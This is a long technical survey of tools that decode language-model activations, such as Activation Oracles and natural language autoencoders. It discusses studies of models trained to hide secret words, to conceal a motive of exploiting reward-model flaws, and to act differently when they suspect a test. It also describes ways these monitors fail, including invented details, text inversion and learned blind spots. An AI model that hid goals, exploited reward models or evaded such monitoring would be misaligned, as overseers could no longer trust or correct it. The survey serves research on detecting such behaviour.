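Predicting nearby text needs no labels, so researchers can produce as many examples as they like. But it also trains the oracle in text inversion, the skill that made earlier decoders' answers hard to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues saw the same risk in the classification tasks, so they supplied only one activation in two thirds of those examples. Text prediction still seems to have been worth including, because with the total fixed at 400,000 examples, adding it improved most scores even though it left fewer question-answering examples.

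### Models with a secret word

To test whether a decoder can recover something that isn't in the text, researchers need a target model with a known secret. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, built 20 such models based on the party game Taboo. They finetuned each copy of Gemma 2 9B on short conversations in which the assistant gives hints about one word, such as "smile", but neither the assistant nor the user says it. The word appears nowhere in the training data, so the model has to infer it.

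These models never revealed the word when asked directly. A separate language model that read their hints guessed it 54.5% of the time. The logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to activations from the middle of the network to see which words they make most likely, found it 16.5% of the time.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, the same group (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) then added two other kinds of secret. They trained models that assume the user is a man or a woman but deny knowing which, and a model that follows an instruction written in Base64, a standard encoding, without revealing it. They also made the test harder by mixing in ten times as much ordinary chat data, because in an earlier version without it, methods that read activations had found the secret word unrealistically easily.

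Karvonen and colleagues gave their oracle activations from prompts that demand the secret. The targets give harmless non-answers to these prompts. The researchers asked the oracle questions such as "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle had never been trained on activations from a finetuned model.

| What the target hides | Activation Oracle | Best earlier method using activations |
|---|---|---|
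| A secret word | 21% | 4% |
| An encoded instruction | 59% | 52% |
| Training on harmful advice | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 |

The oracle also beat the earlier methods at naming the user's gender. For the encoded instruction, prompting worked better than any method that used activations. Cywiński and colleagues had achieved success rates above 90% by writing the start of a confession and letting the target finish it.

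In the test on harmful advice, the oracle received the difference between a finetuned model's activations and the original model's on the same innocent request, such as one for a joke about a barista and a physicist. An AI agent read the oracle's descriptions and tried to work out what the finetuning had been about. A score of 2 meant the agent had identified the topic, such as risky financial advice. Higher scores required noticing that the model had become unsafe, and most of these models hadn't become unsafe outside that topic.

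The secret-word result is good evidence that the oracle gets information from activations. A perfect reconstruction of the prompt wouldn't contain the word, and the oracle couldn't know from its own training which word a particular target was hiding. But the result doesn't show that the target's activations contained the word itself. They may have held ideas for hints, from which the oracle inferred the word much as the separate model did from written hints. The low score is also hard to interpret because, as Cywiński and colleagues point out, a target can refuse to answer without retrieving its secret.

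### Better scores on PersonaQA

The LatentQA decoders had mostly failed to report the shuffled facts in PersonaQA and often guessed from a person's name instead. Karvonen and colleagues built their own shuffled version of the dataset with 100 invented people. On three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained decoder to about 14% for the fully trained oracle. The fully trained oracle reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5, but oracles with less varied training did about as well.

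Guessing from the name would usually fail here, so the improvement suggests that the activations held some of the facts and that the earlier decoders failed partly because their training was narrow. But the targets answered correctly more than 80% of the time when asked ordinary questions, so the oracles missed most of what could be learned by asking the targets directly. The comparison with the earlier study is also only rough, because the two studies used different people, models and finetuning.

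When the researchers turned the same facts into yes-or-no questions, the targets were right only about 55% of the time, close to chance. The oracles for Llama and Qwen did better than the targets. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that an oracle may reach information that the target has trouble using in some formats. If so, the oracle may be recovering a fact, such as a person's favourite sport, and then comparing it with "hockey", which the target fails to do. This would be a small inference, like the van reporter's comparison with the bridge.

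### Keeping the text the same

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, tried the released Qwen oracles on questions closer to those a safety team might ask. The answers were often too vague to be wrong. Of 77 answers about a model's reasoning on varied problems, an AI judge rated 49.4% vague or generic. When the oracles gave details, the details were often made up.

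Even correct answers could come from text inversion, so the researchers designed tasks in which nearby text would not help. In one, they gave Qwen3 32B either a complete problem, such as one that states a pool's length and width, or a version that gives only the pool's area. They then found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that the model wrote while reasoning about both versions, so the same words followed different problems.

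The oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. It never correctly identified what was missing, and it reported missing information 59% of the time when the problem was complete. This is strong evidence that its answers depended on the words, but weaker evidence that it overlooked something the target knew, because Qwen itself may not have detected the gap. A probe that could distinguish the two sets of activations would help show whether it had.

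In an arithmetic test, Qwen had to answer without showing its work, and the oracle had to predict the answer from activations just before Qwen wrote it. The oracle kept answering 10 or 12, whether the correct answer was 138 or −8369. The researchers didn't check whether the right number was among the oracle's next most likely answers, so the oracle may have had some information that its first choice didn't reveal.

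Another experiment tested for flattery. When given a hint about the user's preference, Qwen changed its answer to a moral question and justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle distinguished these cases from unhinted ones with an AUROC of 0.60. A probe scored 0.77, but its score came from the examples it had trained on, so the true gap is probably smaller. The experiment used only 20 prompts.

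The oracles did somewhat better at explaining why Qwen was about to change course in its reasoning, usually at a word like "Wait". About 10% of their answers were correct and specific. The share fell to about 5%, or roughly 100 of 2,300 cases, when the researchers removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text alone.

They then edited the reasoning before the word "Wait" in 15 examples so that Qwen would change course for a different reason. In one, Qwen was checking that 17 × 23 = 391, using an algebraic identity in the original reasoning and the last digit in the edited version. The oracle correctly changed its answer from identities to digits, even though it received only the activations for ". Wait," both times. But "units digit" appeared just before that point in the edited version. Whenever the oracle's answer changed correctly, it repeated a nearby keyword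 like this.

An oracle that does this is certainly using the activations, since the keyword isn't in the words it was given. But it has recovered something the target read or wrote, which anyone with the transcript could see, and it may have worked out the reason for the change on its own. This is close to what ARC's human simulator does.

### Censored topics

Qwen models can often state facts about subjects that the Chinese government censors, but they lie about these subjects or refuse to discuss them. The models therefore look like a natural test for eliciting latent knowledge. The researchers asked Qwen about the persecution of Falun Gong, the 1989 events at Tiananmen Square and the detention camps for Uyghurs, then asked the oracle what Qwen was hiding.

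The oracle could always tell these topics from ordinary ones, but that is an easy task. An ordinary copy of Qwen with only the transcript did about as well on most prompts, and it gave more detail on Falun Gong and the Uyghurs. The oracle also revealed censored facts without activations, sometimes more readily than with them. Finetuning seems to have weakened its censorship, so it could answer from what Qwen had already learned. Jakkli and colleagues conclude that the oracle answered mostly from its own knowledge.

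The target probably stores the same facts, since the oracle started as a copy of it. But if the oracle answers the same way without activations, its answers can't show whether the target was thinking of those facts while it refused to answer.

### Where oracles beat a reader of the text

The most convincing positive result came from steering. The researchers added a direction for pirates to Qwen's activations and asked the oracle whether the model was behaving strangely. At a strength of 0.15, steering barely changed the text, and the oracle detected the change while a language model that read only the text did not. By 0.5, the change was obvious in the output. Text inversion can't easily explain the detection at 0.15, though steering is a larger and simpler disturbance than most hidden beliefs would be.

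Oracles also recovered surrounding text better than a model that saw only the words at the chosen position.

| Task | Activation Oracle | Model with only the words |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next words | about 38% | 29.8% |
| Recovering the preceding words | about 45% | 19.5% |
| Choosing why the model changed course | 66% | 47% |

The first two rows measure overlap with the correct words. The large gap on preceding words shows that the oracle can extract information about earlier text from activations. It learned to do this in training, and this ability makes its other answers ambiguous. The result for changes of course is more relevant to ELK, but it comes from 15 multiple-choice questions, so the difference is about three questions.

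### Better oracles and AObench

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to fix the oracles' vague and made-up answers. They suspected that LatentQA's questions had encouraged both, because the answers were often hard to find in the activations and the oracle had to guess. To get better questions, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a target's written reasoning in two. Claude then wrote a question about the later part that would be hard to answer from the text of the earlier part but might be answerable from the target's activations on that text.

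They also trained the oracle to predict text the target had written instead of ordinary web pages, gave it activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, and added them at twice the strength. To measure the effect, they built AObench, a set of 11 tasks that includes secret words, flattery, missing information and arithmetic. One task supplies activations for identical words from different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ meaningfully. On a scale where 0 is chance, the original recipe scored 0.244 and the full new one 0.435. The new questions alone raised the score to 0.310. The oracle's answers also became less vague, and its score for avoiding made-up claims rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. The researchers still describe the gains in capability as marginal and say the main benefit is that the oracles are easier to use.

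Bauer and colleagues argue that some of the earlier failures came from how people measured the oracles. Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On a flattery task, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time, but comparing its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83. This bias can't fully explain the weak result from Jakkli and colleagues, because their 0.60 was already an AUROC. The number of activations also matters. When asked why the target was about to change course, the original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. An ordinary Qwen3 8B given the full text scored below 2.10.

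That comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the ordinary model had no training on such questions. In a footnote, Bauer and colleagues describe a better one, in which they trained a model on the same tasks but gave it all the preceding text instead of the activations. This model did about as well as the oracle. They ran the test only once, early in the project, and don't consider it strong evidence. If the result held up, an oracle would offer little advantage for monitoring an unmodified model whose text people can already read. An oracle could still help with a finetuned target, because a text-reading model that started from the original model would not have learned the target's secret.

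The group wants to train oracles directly on finetuned models' activations, but *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that this can leave an oracle unable to report particular concepts.

### Confidence in an oracle's answer

Oracles usually answer even when they have little evidence. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested whether people could tell good answers from bad ones. They used secret-word targets because only one answer is correct and the oracle has to get it from the activations. There were 20 words and the prompt was otherwise the same for each, so an oracle without activations could be right at most one time in twenty.

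One experiment compared several measures of confidence on four oracles, with 6,000 samples each. The measures were a number from 0 to 100 that the oracle wrote, how often it repeated its most common answer across 20 samples, and its probability for each of the 20 possible words. The table gives accuracy for free answers and for choosing the most probable of the 20 words, along with each measure's AUROC for separating correct answers from wrong ones.

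| Oracle | Free answer correct | Choice from 20 correct | Written number | Agreement of samples | Probability among 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The confidence number the oracles wrote was useless. Gemma 2 wrote 100 almost every time, and Qwen3.6 was on average more confident when it was wrong. Choosing from the list of 20 words gave much better answers because nearly all the wrong free answers weren't on the list. The oracles instead wrote words like "secret" or "password", often copied from their own question or the target's prompt. In a third to a half of these cases, the correct word was the most probable of the 20. A wrong free answer therefore doesn't mean the oracle found nothing in the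 activations.

Torrielli and colleagues recognise that an auditor looking for an unknown secret won't have a list. The list also forces the oracle to name a word, even when the target has no secret. Filtering answers by agreement between samples needs no list. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues kept only answers that at least 80% of ten samples agreed on, which raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%. But only 19.4% of the cases remained, so they discarded about three in five of the correct answers.

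These tests measure whether confidence matches correctness. With a secret word, a correct answer must depend on the target, so correctness is good evidence that the oracle read the target. But on a censored topic, an oracle could be confident, correct and well calibrated while answering from its own memory.

### Checks before crediting the target

Before a reader concludes from an oracle's answer that the target knew something, it is reasonable to ask for these checks:

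- **No activations.** The oracle should do clearly worse without them. Jakkli and colleagues want this to become a standard test.
- **A text reader with everything the target saw.** When they tested a language model on changes of course, it got 0 of 181 right from the words at the chosen position but 51 right when it also had the user's prompt. Comparing an oracle with a reader of a few words makes the oracle look better than it is. Ideally, the text reader should have the same training as the oracle.
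- **The same words in different contexts.** The answer should change when the target's state does. If it doesn't, a probe can help to show whether there was any difference to report.
- **A target without the property.** Cywiński and colleagues applied their methods to the original model as well as to the secret-keeping one, and found that its activations generally didn't help anyone guess the secret.
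- **Settings chosen in advance.** For Qwen3.6 27B, Torrielli and colleagues got 6% accuracy with activations from the middle of the network and 41% from three quarters of the way through. In a real audit, nobody has the correct answers needed to pick the better layer.
- **Options in both orders.** *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in "evaluation or deployment", then swaps the two words and averages the results, because an oracle may favour whichever option came last.

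An oracle could pass all of these checks and still make the inference itself. Anthropic, where some of the Activation Oracles researchers work, gives the example of a target whose activations encode several clues about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle trained on user demographics might draw that conclusion from the same activations. This oracle would fail without activations, its answer would change with the target's state, and a text reader might miss some of the clues.

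One way to check whether the target itself reached the conclusion is to test whether it acts on it, for example by assuming that Irish tax rules apply. Another is to compare the oracle with a linear probe, which can do much less inference. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles with extra training on narrow tasks consistently matched linear probes but never significantly beat them, so on those tasks the oracle probably added little of its own. But they consider oracles most useful for complex, open-ended questions that a linear probe can't answer, such as why a model changed its answer.

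## Natural language autoencoders and the reconstruction test

Activation Oracles learn mostly from questions whose answers researchers can find in the target's text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), published by Anthropic researchers in May 2026, describes a way to train a decoder without such answers. One language model learns to describe an activation in English, and a second learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The paper calls the pair a natural language autoencoder. An autoencoder learns to compress data and restore it, and here the compressed form is a few short paragraphs of text.

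### Writing a description and rebuilding the activation

Both models start as copies of the target. The first, the verbalizer, gets a fixed prompt asking it to explain a vector, with the target's activation in place of one word. The second, the reconstructor, keeps only the target's layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description and outputs a list of numbers as long as the activation. The researchers scale every activation to length 1, so only its direction counts. Training minimises the average squared distance between the two:

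loss = average of |h − ĥ|²

where h is the target's activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − loss ÷ (average of |h − m|²)

where m is the mean of all the activations. Always guessing the mean scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If the average squared distance is 0.5 from the activations to their mean and 0.15 from the activations to the rebuilt ones, the score is 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.5 = 0.7.

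An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore give both models a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise each one by listing the features a language model would use to predict the next words, so the summaries are guesses about what a model is thinking. The verbalizer learns to write the summary from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This typically brings the score to 0.3–0.4.

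The verbalizer is then trained with reinforcement learning. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each one, and the descriptions that give smaller errors are made more likely. The reconstructor is trained on the same descriptions to reduce its error. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its writing after the warm start. The final scores were between 0.6 and 0.8. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even though the score rose, because nothing in the loss requires readable English.

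### What a good reconstruction can show

A high reconstruction score shows that the descriptions depend on the activations and carry a lot of information about them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the description takes the place of an ordinary autoencoder's compressed code, which has to be decodable but doesn't have to be true.

A description can also include things the target never computed. In the van example, one description might give the departure time and the speed, and another the departure time and the time of arrival at the border. The verbalizer and reconstructor are copies of the same model, so if one has learned the distance to the border, the other probably has too. The reconstructor can then calculate the speed from the arrival time. Both descriptions could earn the same reward, although the target never computed the arrival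 time. A third description might add that the van is red, which wouldn't lower the reward if the reconstructor had learned to ignore such remarks.

Copying the input would score even better. The reconstructor starts with the target's own early layers, so it could run them on a description that repeated the whole text and get almost exactly the right activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent complete copying by limiting descriptions to under 500 tokens and using longer texts, but their verbalizers still sometimes quote the input. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that a reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, scored 0.64. An autoencoder with activations from 12 consecutive positions scored about 0.8. A reporter that repeated a dozen tokens would therefore achieve most of that score without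 reporting anything the target had concluded.

Changing the warm start gives the most direct evidence that reconstruction doesn't guarantee truth. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner warm-started Qwen2.5-7B autoencoders on entirely implausible statements. After training, these autoencoders scored nearly as well as ones with a plausible start, but 99.3% of the statements they produced were implausible. Irrelevant statements in the warm-start data did less damage. Much of the plausibility of Anthropic's descriptions may therefore come from Opus's guesses rather than from the reconstruction test.

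One possible explanation is that the two models develop a private code, in which word choice or order carries information that a human reader can't see. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. This is fairly good evidence against such a code in their autoencoders. But a false statement can still help the reconstructor after it has been paraphrased.

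Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the reconstructor could at least reject false statements. On one released autoencoder, the true description fitted its activation better than descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It fitted better than descriptions that differed from it by one false claim in only 60.2% of comparisons (standard error 6.7 points), which isn't clearly better than guessing. There were only 35 of these harder comparisons, and the "true" descriptions were the verbalizer's own, so they may already have contained errors. Denamganaï attributes the weakness to the loss, which doesn't require a description to rule out a rival account of the same activation.

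The test can also fail to reward a true statement. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four equally likely activations of length 1, pointing right, left, up and down. With no description, a reconstructor that guesses "right" has squared errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, an average of 2. The description "horizontal" narrows the choice to right and left, but the errors are then 0 and 4, which also average 2. No other guess of length 1 does better. The verbalizer would get no reward for this true and useful statement because the two remaining possibilities cancel out.

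### Invented details

Descriptions often contain plainly false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call these confabulations and studied them by running the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 split the descriptions into claims and checked each one against the text. Broad claims about the theme were right more often than specific ones. For example, a description of a passage on Korean historical records got the subject right but named a source that the passage didn't mention.

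They then deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. These effects were averages and very noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on a single claim.

Repetition was a more practical check. The researchers described the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often a claim about the final token had appeared earlier. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. This check should help with details that the verbalizer invents at random, but much less with claims it infers. If neighbouring activations contain the same clues, the verbalizer may draw the same conclusion from each, whether or not the target has drawn it.

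Estimates of the rate of false claims depend on the model and the judge. In Anthropic's experiments, the rate stayed roughly flat during training. Lek and colleagues reran the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. In the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released, 76% to 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. For a text about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, the description gave that name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

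False names can still be useful to the reconstructor. "James" may tell it that the text mentions a man's first name, even if the man was called Mike. A forum post, *Anthropic's NLA(Natural Language Autoencoder) is mostly confabulated... until I fixed the reward*, reports an experiment on Qwen3.6-27B in which about 90% of specific claims had no support in the input. Replacing names, numbers and quotations with others of the same kind lowered the fraction of variance explained by 0.219, while rewriting the general topics and style lowered it by 0.072. The same test on Anthropic's released models gave drops of 0.394 and 0.103. The replacements changed true and false details together, so this doesn't prove that the false ones carried information, but they probably carried a good deal of it, since so many of the details were unsupported.

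A decoder can make many unsupported claims without being wrong about the target. Lek and colleagues count a claim as supported only if the text states or entails it. If a target has wrongly inferred that a user is Russian, an accurate description of that belief would count as unsupported. Invented names are hard to explain this way, but the claims that matter most for ELK are the ones the text can't confirm.

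### Evidence that descriptions draw on the target

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned the language well before the model used it, though nobody had asked the verbalizer about Russian. This led the researchers to suspect that the model's training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers, and they later found such data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that unprompted answers like these are stronger evidence than an oracle's reply to a leading question. This seems right, given how easily the earlier decoder agreed that New Zealand's currency was the shekel.

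They also tested the autoencoder in an auditing game. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The model had learned about the flaws from invented documents describing an Oxford study. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, an auditing agent without access to the training data found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder, and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools.

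The verbalizer for this experiment started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had the same memory of the Oxford study. If it recognised a typical quirk, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, it could have mentioned the study from memory, even if the target wasn't drawing on that memory at the time. This hardly matters to an auditor, because the memory came from the target's weights, but it matters to anyone who wants to know why the target added the chocolate.

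A verbalizer trained before the secret existed avoids this problem. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that such verbalizers, without further training, recover words that a model learned to conceal in later finetuning. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the finetuned model's and used a verbalizer to describe the difference. This revealed the secret word for most of their models. The verbalizer couldn't have learned the secret in its own training, though it may have inferred the word from ideas for hints in the activations.

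Bazzani and Mossing looked for knowledge that a model has but doesn't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. For almost all of their 32 phrasings of the questions, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the text. They take this as a sign of latent knowledge. But the verbalizer that wrote the descriptions might have drawn the conclusions itself from clues in the activations, since it had learned to comment on texts in a way that an ordinary Qwen hasn't. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so a more capable reader can reach these conclusions without Qwen's activations.

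Bazzani and Mossing cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues on predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several ways of reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, did no better than the transcript alone. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may hold little information about whether the behaviour would change.

### Evaluation awareness and the edited rhyme

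A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 had a chance to blackmail an engineer and declined without mentioning any suspicion, but the description of one of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described 50 random tokens from each response and counted the model as aware in a transcript if any description indicated awareness. Because nobody can observe what the model believed, they checked whether this measure moved in the expected direction.

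- They compared tests with real use. The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced suspicion. It was 26% on a well-known coding benchmark and below 1% on ordinary Claude conversations.
- They steered the model towards and away from the idea of being tested. On all six evaluations in this experiment, the measure rose and fell accordingly.
- They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same in each, though several of the changes were within the noise.

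Two of these checks are equally consistent with a verbalizer that does its own inference, because someone reading only the text would also suspect a test more often when the prompt looks like one and less often after a realistic rewrite. Steering is better evidence because the researchers changed the activations directly, but it shows only that the verbalizer can detect a strong signal that they added. The researchers don't claim that the measure is calibrated. On the blackmail test it was lower than the rate at which the model openly voiced suspicion, apparently because 50 tokens were too few to capture that suspicion.

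Fraser-Taliente and colleagues considered asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test. They preferred the autoencoder partly because a follow-up question lets the model combine clues it hadn't combined before. They speculate that a verbalizer is less able to do this because it sees only one activation. That probably limits its inference somewhat, but a verbalizer would still get all the clues it needs from the target whose activations hold several clues that a user is Irish.

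The researchers also tested whether a description's content affects the target. They gave Opus the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the description of the activation at the end of the line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into activations, and the researchers added the difference to Opus's activation. With enough steering, Opus stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". The steering succeeded about half the time, and some of the endings were odd.

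The experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn a description into a change that the target acts on. Like other interventions, it doesn't prove that the original description was accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognise that the edit might just make the word "mouse" more likely, so they ran a second experiment in which the system prompt rewarded even numbers but the user asked for an odd one. Opus usually gave an even number. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and the resulting steering made odd numbers more common than a random change did. This is the stronger result because the edit didn't name an odd number, but Opus's behaviour in this setting was brittle and they couldn't reproduce it through the public API.

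### The limitations Anthropic lists

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list five limitations in their introduction:

- Descriptions can contradict themselves or make false claims about the text, and it is hard to tell whether broader claims about the model's processing are accurate.
- Nobody can determine which part of an activation led to a particular claim.
- The verbalizer is a full language model, so it can make inferences beyond what the activation stores.
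- Training and use take a lot of computation. Reinforcement learning for a model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 specialised processors, and each description takes several hundred tokens.
- With enough training, the verbalizer might copy the input or produce text that only the reconstructor understands.

The third is reporter-side inference. The researchers later say they worry most that the verbalizer may describe structure that isn't there, but none of their experiments measures how often this happens. They add that some information may be impossible for a model to put into words, and that the choice of layer matters. In the auditing game, autoencoders for a later layer named individual quirks but never the reward-model motive behind them.

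The forum post *Interpretability is becoming increasingly uninterpretable* objects that these autoencoders are black boxes like the models they explain, and that researchers train and evaluate them on guesses about what activations contain. The warm start is the clearest example of relying on such guesses.

### Other ways to constrain a decoder

Huang and colleagues built a decoder that has to route each activation through a learned set of concepts, only a few of which can be active at a time. Another part of the system answers questions from the active concepts. If "departs at 14:00" and "30 km/h" are active, the decoder can still infer when the van reaches the border. But a reviewer can see the premises and notice that no concept for a late arrival was active. With a natural language autoencoder, the premises and the conclusion may appear in the same paragraph with nothing to distinguish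 them. However, people still have to interpret the decoder's concepts, and the set may not include the one they need.

Chalnev's cycle-consistent activation oracles, developed independently at about the same time as Anthropic's method, use nearly the same test. A verbalizer describes an activation, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description. Lek and colleagues report that Chalnev's warm start instead trained the verbalizer on questions like LatentQA's and on predicting nearby text. This avoids Opus's guesses about what a model is thinking, but it gives the verbalizer practice at text inversion. The reinforcement learning then rewards reconstruction, so the objections to the reconstruction test apply here too.

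### Attempts at repair

The simplest fix is to add a reward for facts. The forum post on confabulation measures what share of the names and numbers in a description also appear in the input. Over 800 further training steps, this share rose from 0.124 to 0.417, and the fraction of variance explained rose slightly, from 0.413 to 0.419. The false details were therefore not needed for good reconstruction. But this reward only counts exact matches with the input, so it would penalise a verbalizer for naming a secret that the target never wrote down, and reward it for copying.

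Bazzani and Mossing used a language model as the judge instead. It rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, but ignored claims it couldn't check, such as those about the model's inner state, so those claims had no direct supervision. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Restricting it to the last 50 rounds made the checkable claims considerably more accurate and did little harm to results on other tests, except for detecting steering. They also found that longer training made the descriptions worse at revealing a book's period or how a model had solved a maths problem, even while reconstruction kept improving.

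Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task. In their Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the description together with a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. In the example with four directions, a noisy copy might be about equally close to "right" and "up". The word "horizontal" then rules out "up", so the verbalizer now gets some reward for using it. The table gives the percentage of claims that the text contradicted or didn't support.

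| Target model | Anthropic's released version | Same method, retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | not released | 81.3 | 72.8 |

Accuracy on questions about the text stayed within a point of the retrained version's. This is an improvement, but most claims still lacked support, and Lek and colleagues accept that a richer reconstruction reward doesn't guarantee faithful descriptions.

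Denamganaï proposes adding a loss term that compares true accounts with false rivals. This would target the weakness directly, but it requires knowing which account is true, and for the target's hidden conclusions that is the original ELK problem. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) instead proposes changing the target so that people can verify explanations of its activations. It tests explanations on stories and marketplace scenes built from templates, where researchers can calculate what each activation should contain. ARC's standard would permit changing the target as long as it still did its original job about as well.

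## Oracles with a blind spot and the reporter's own honesty

In most of the decoder failures so far, the decoder invents details, answers from memory, or draws a conclusion that the target never reached. A decoder can also leave out something that the target's activations contain. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Tobias Bersia and Tatiana Gaintseva (2026) found that ordinary training can cause this, even though nobody rewards the decoder for hiding anything.

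All the models in their experiment were versions of Qwen3-8B. They finetuned copies to keep a secret word, as in the Taboo experiments, using five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag and book). Half were cooperative and helped the user guess the word, while the other half were strict and refused attempts to extract it. They trained some only on the game and others on an equal mix of the game and ordinary chat. This gave 20 finetuned targets, one for each combination of word, style and training mixture.

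The researchers then trained an Activation Oracle on each target's activations, and one "base" oracle on activations from the original Qwen. All the oracles trained on the same kinds of question, so they differed mainly in which model supplied the activations. In the test, an oracle received activations from a target's reply and had to name the secret word. An "own" oracle had trained on a target that hid the same word as the tested target, and a "cross" oracle had trained on a target that hid a different word.

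One could reasonably expect the own oracles to do best, because they had trained on the most similar activations. The table gives the results for cooperative targets that had trained only on the game.

| Oracle | Gave the exact word | Gave the word or a close clue |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 94% | 99% |
| Cross | 71% | 86% |
| Own | 35% | 51% |

The cross oracles scored 23 points below the base oracle on exact answers, so training on a finetuned target seems to do some harm whatever the target's word is. The own oracles scored another 36 points lower on the one word that had been in the background throughout their training. With strict targets, every oracle did worse and the differences were smaller, but the own oracles still didn't reliably beat the cross oracles.

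Bersia and Gaintseva also made targets that hid both "leaf" and "moon". Oracles trained on a leaf target gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and those trained on a moon target did the reverse. The blind spot therefore depends on the oracle's training, not on the target being tested.

They don't establish why this happens. One plausible explanation is that a trace of the word was present in nearly all the training activations but was hardly ever part of a correct answer. Letting the trace influence its answers would have raised the oracle's loss, so training taught the oracle to ignore it. If that is right, an oracle trained on a model with a hidden goal could be worst at reporting the very goal an auditor was looking for, because a goal that affected everything the model did would also leave a trace in nearly all its activations.

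### The word inside the oracle

An own oracle might fail because it never picks up the hidden word, or because it picks it up and doesn't say it. To find out which, Bersia and Gaintseva trained linear probes on the oracles' own activations to identify which of the five words a target was hiding. When the targets were giving hints, probes on a late layer were right 94.3% of the time for the base oracle and 93.0% for the leaf oracle, where guessing would give 20%. These figures average over all five words, but with about 60 examples of each, the leaf oracle's probe would have been right on roughly 65% of the leaf examples even if all its mistakes were there.

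They also applied each oracle's output layer to the same late layer and ranked every possible next token by probability, with rank 1 the most likely. The table gives the median rank of the hidden word when cooperative targets gave hints.

| Hidden word | Base oracle | Oracles trained on the other words | Oracle trained on this word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 1 | 1 to 34 | 97 |
| Flag | 1 | 1 to 13 | 247 |
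| Leaf | 3 | 15 to 367 | 8,788 |
| Moon | 1 | 1 to 29 | 267 |
| Wave | 2 | 7 to 48 | 252 |

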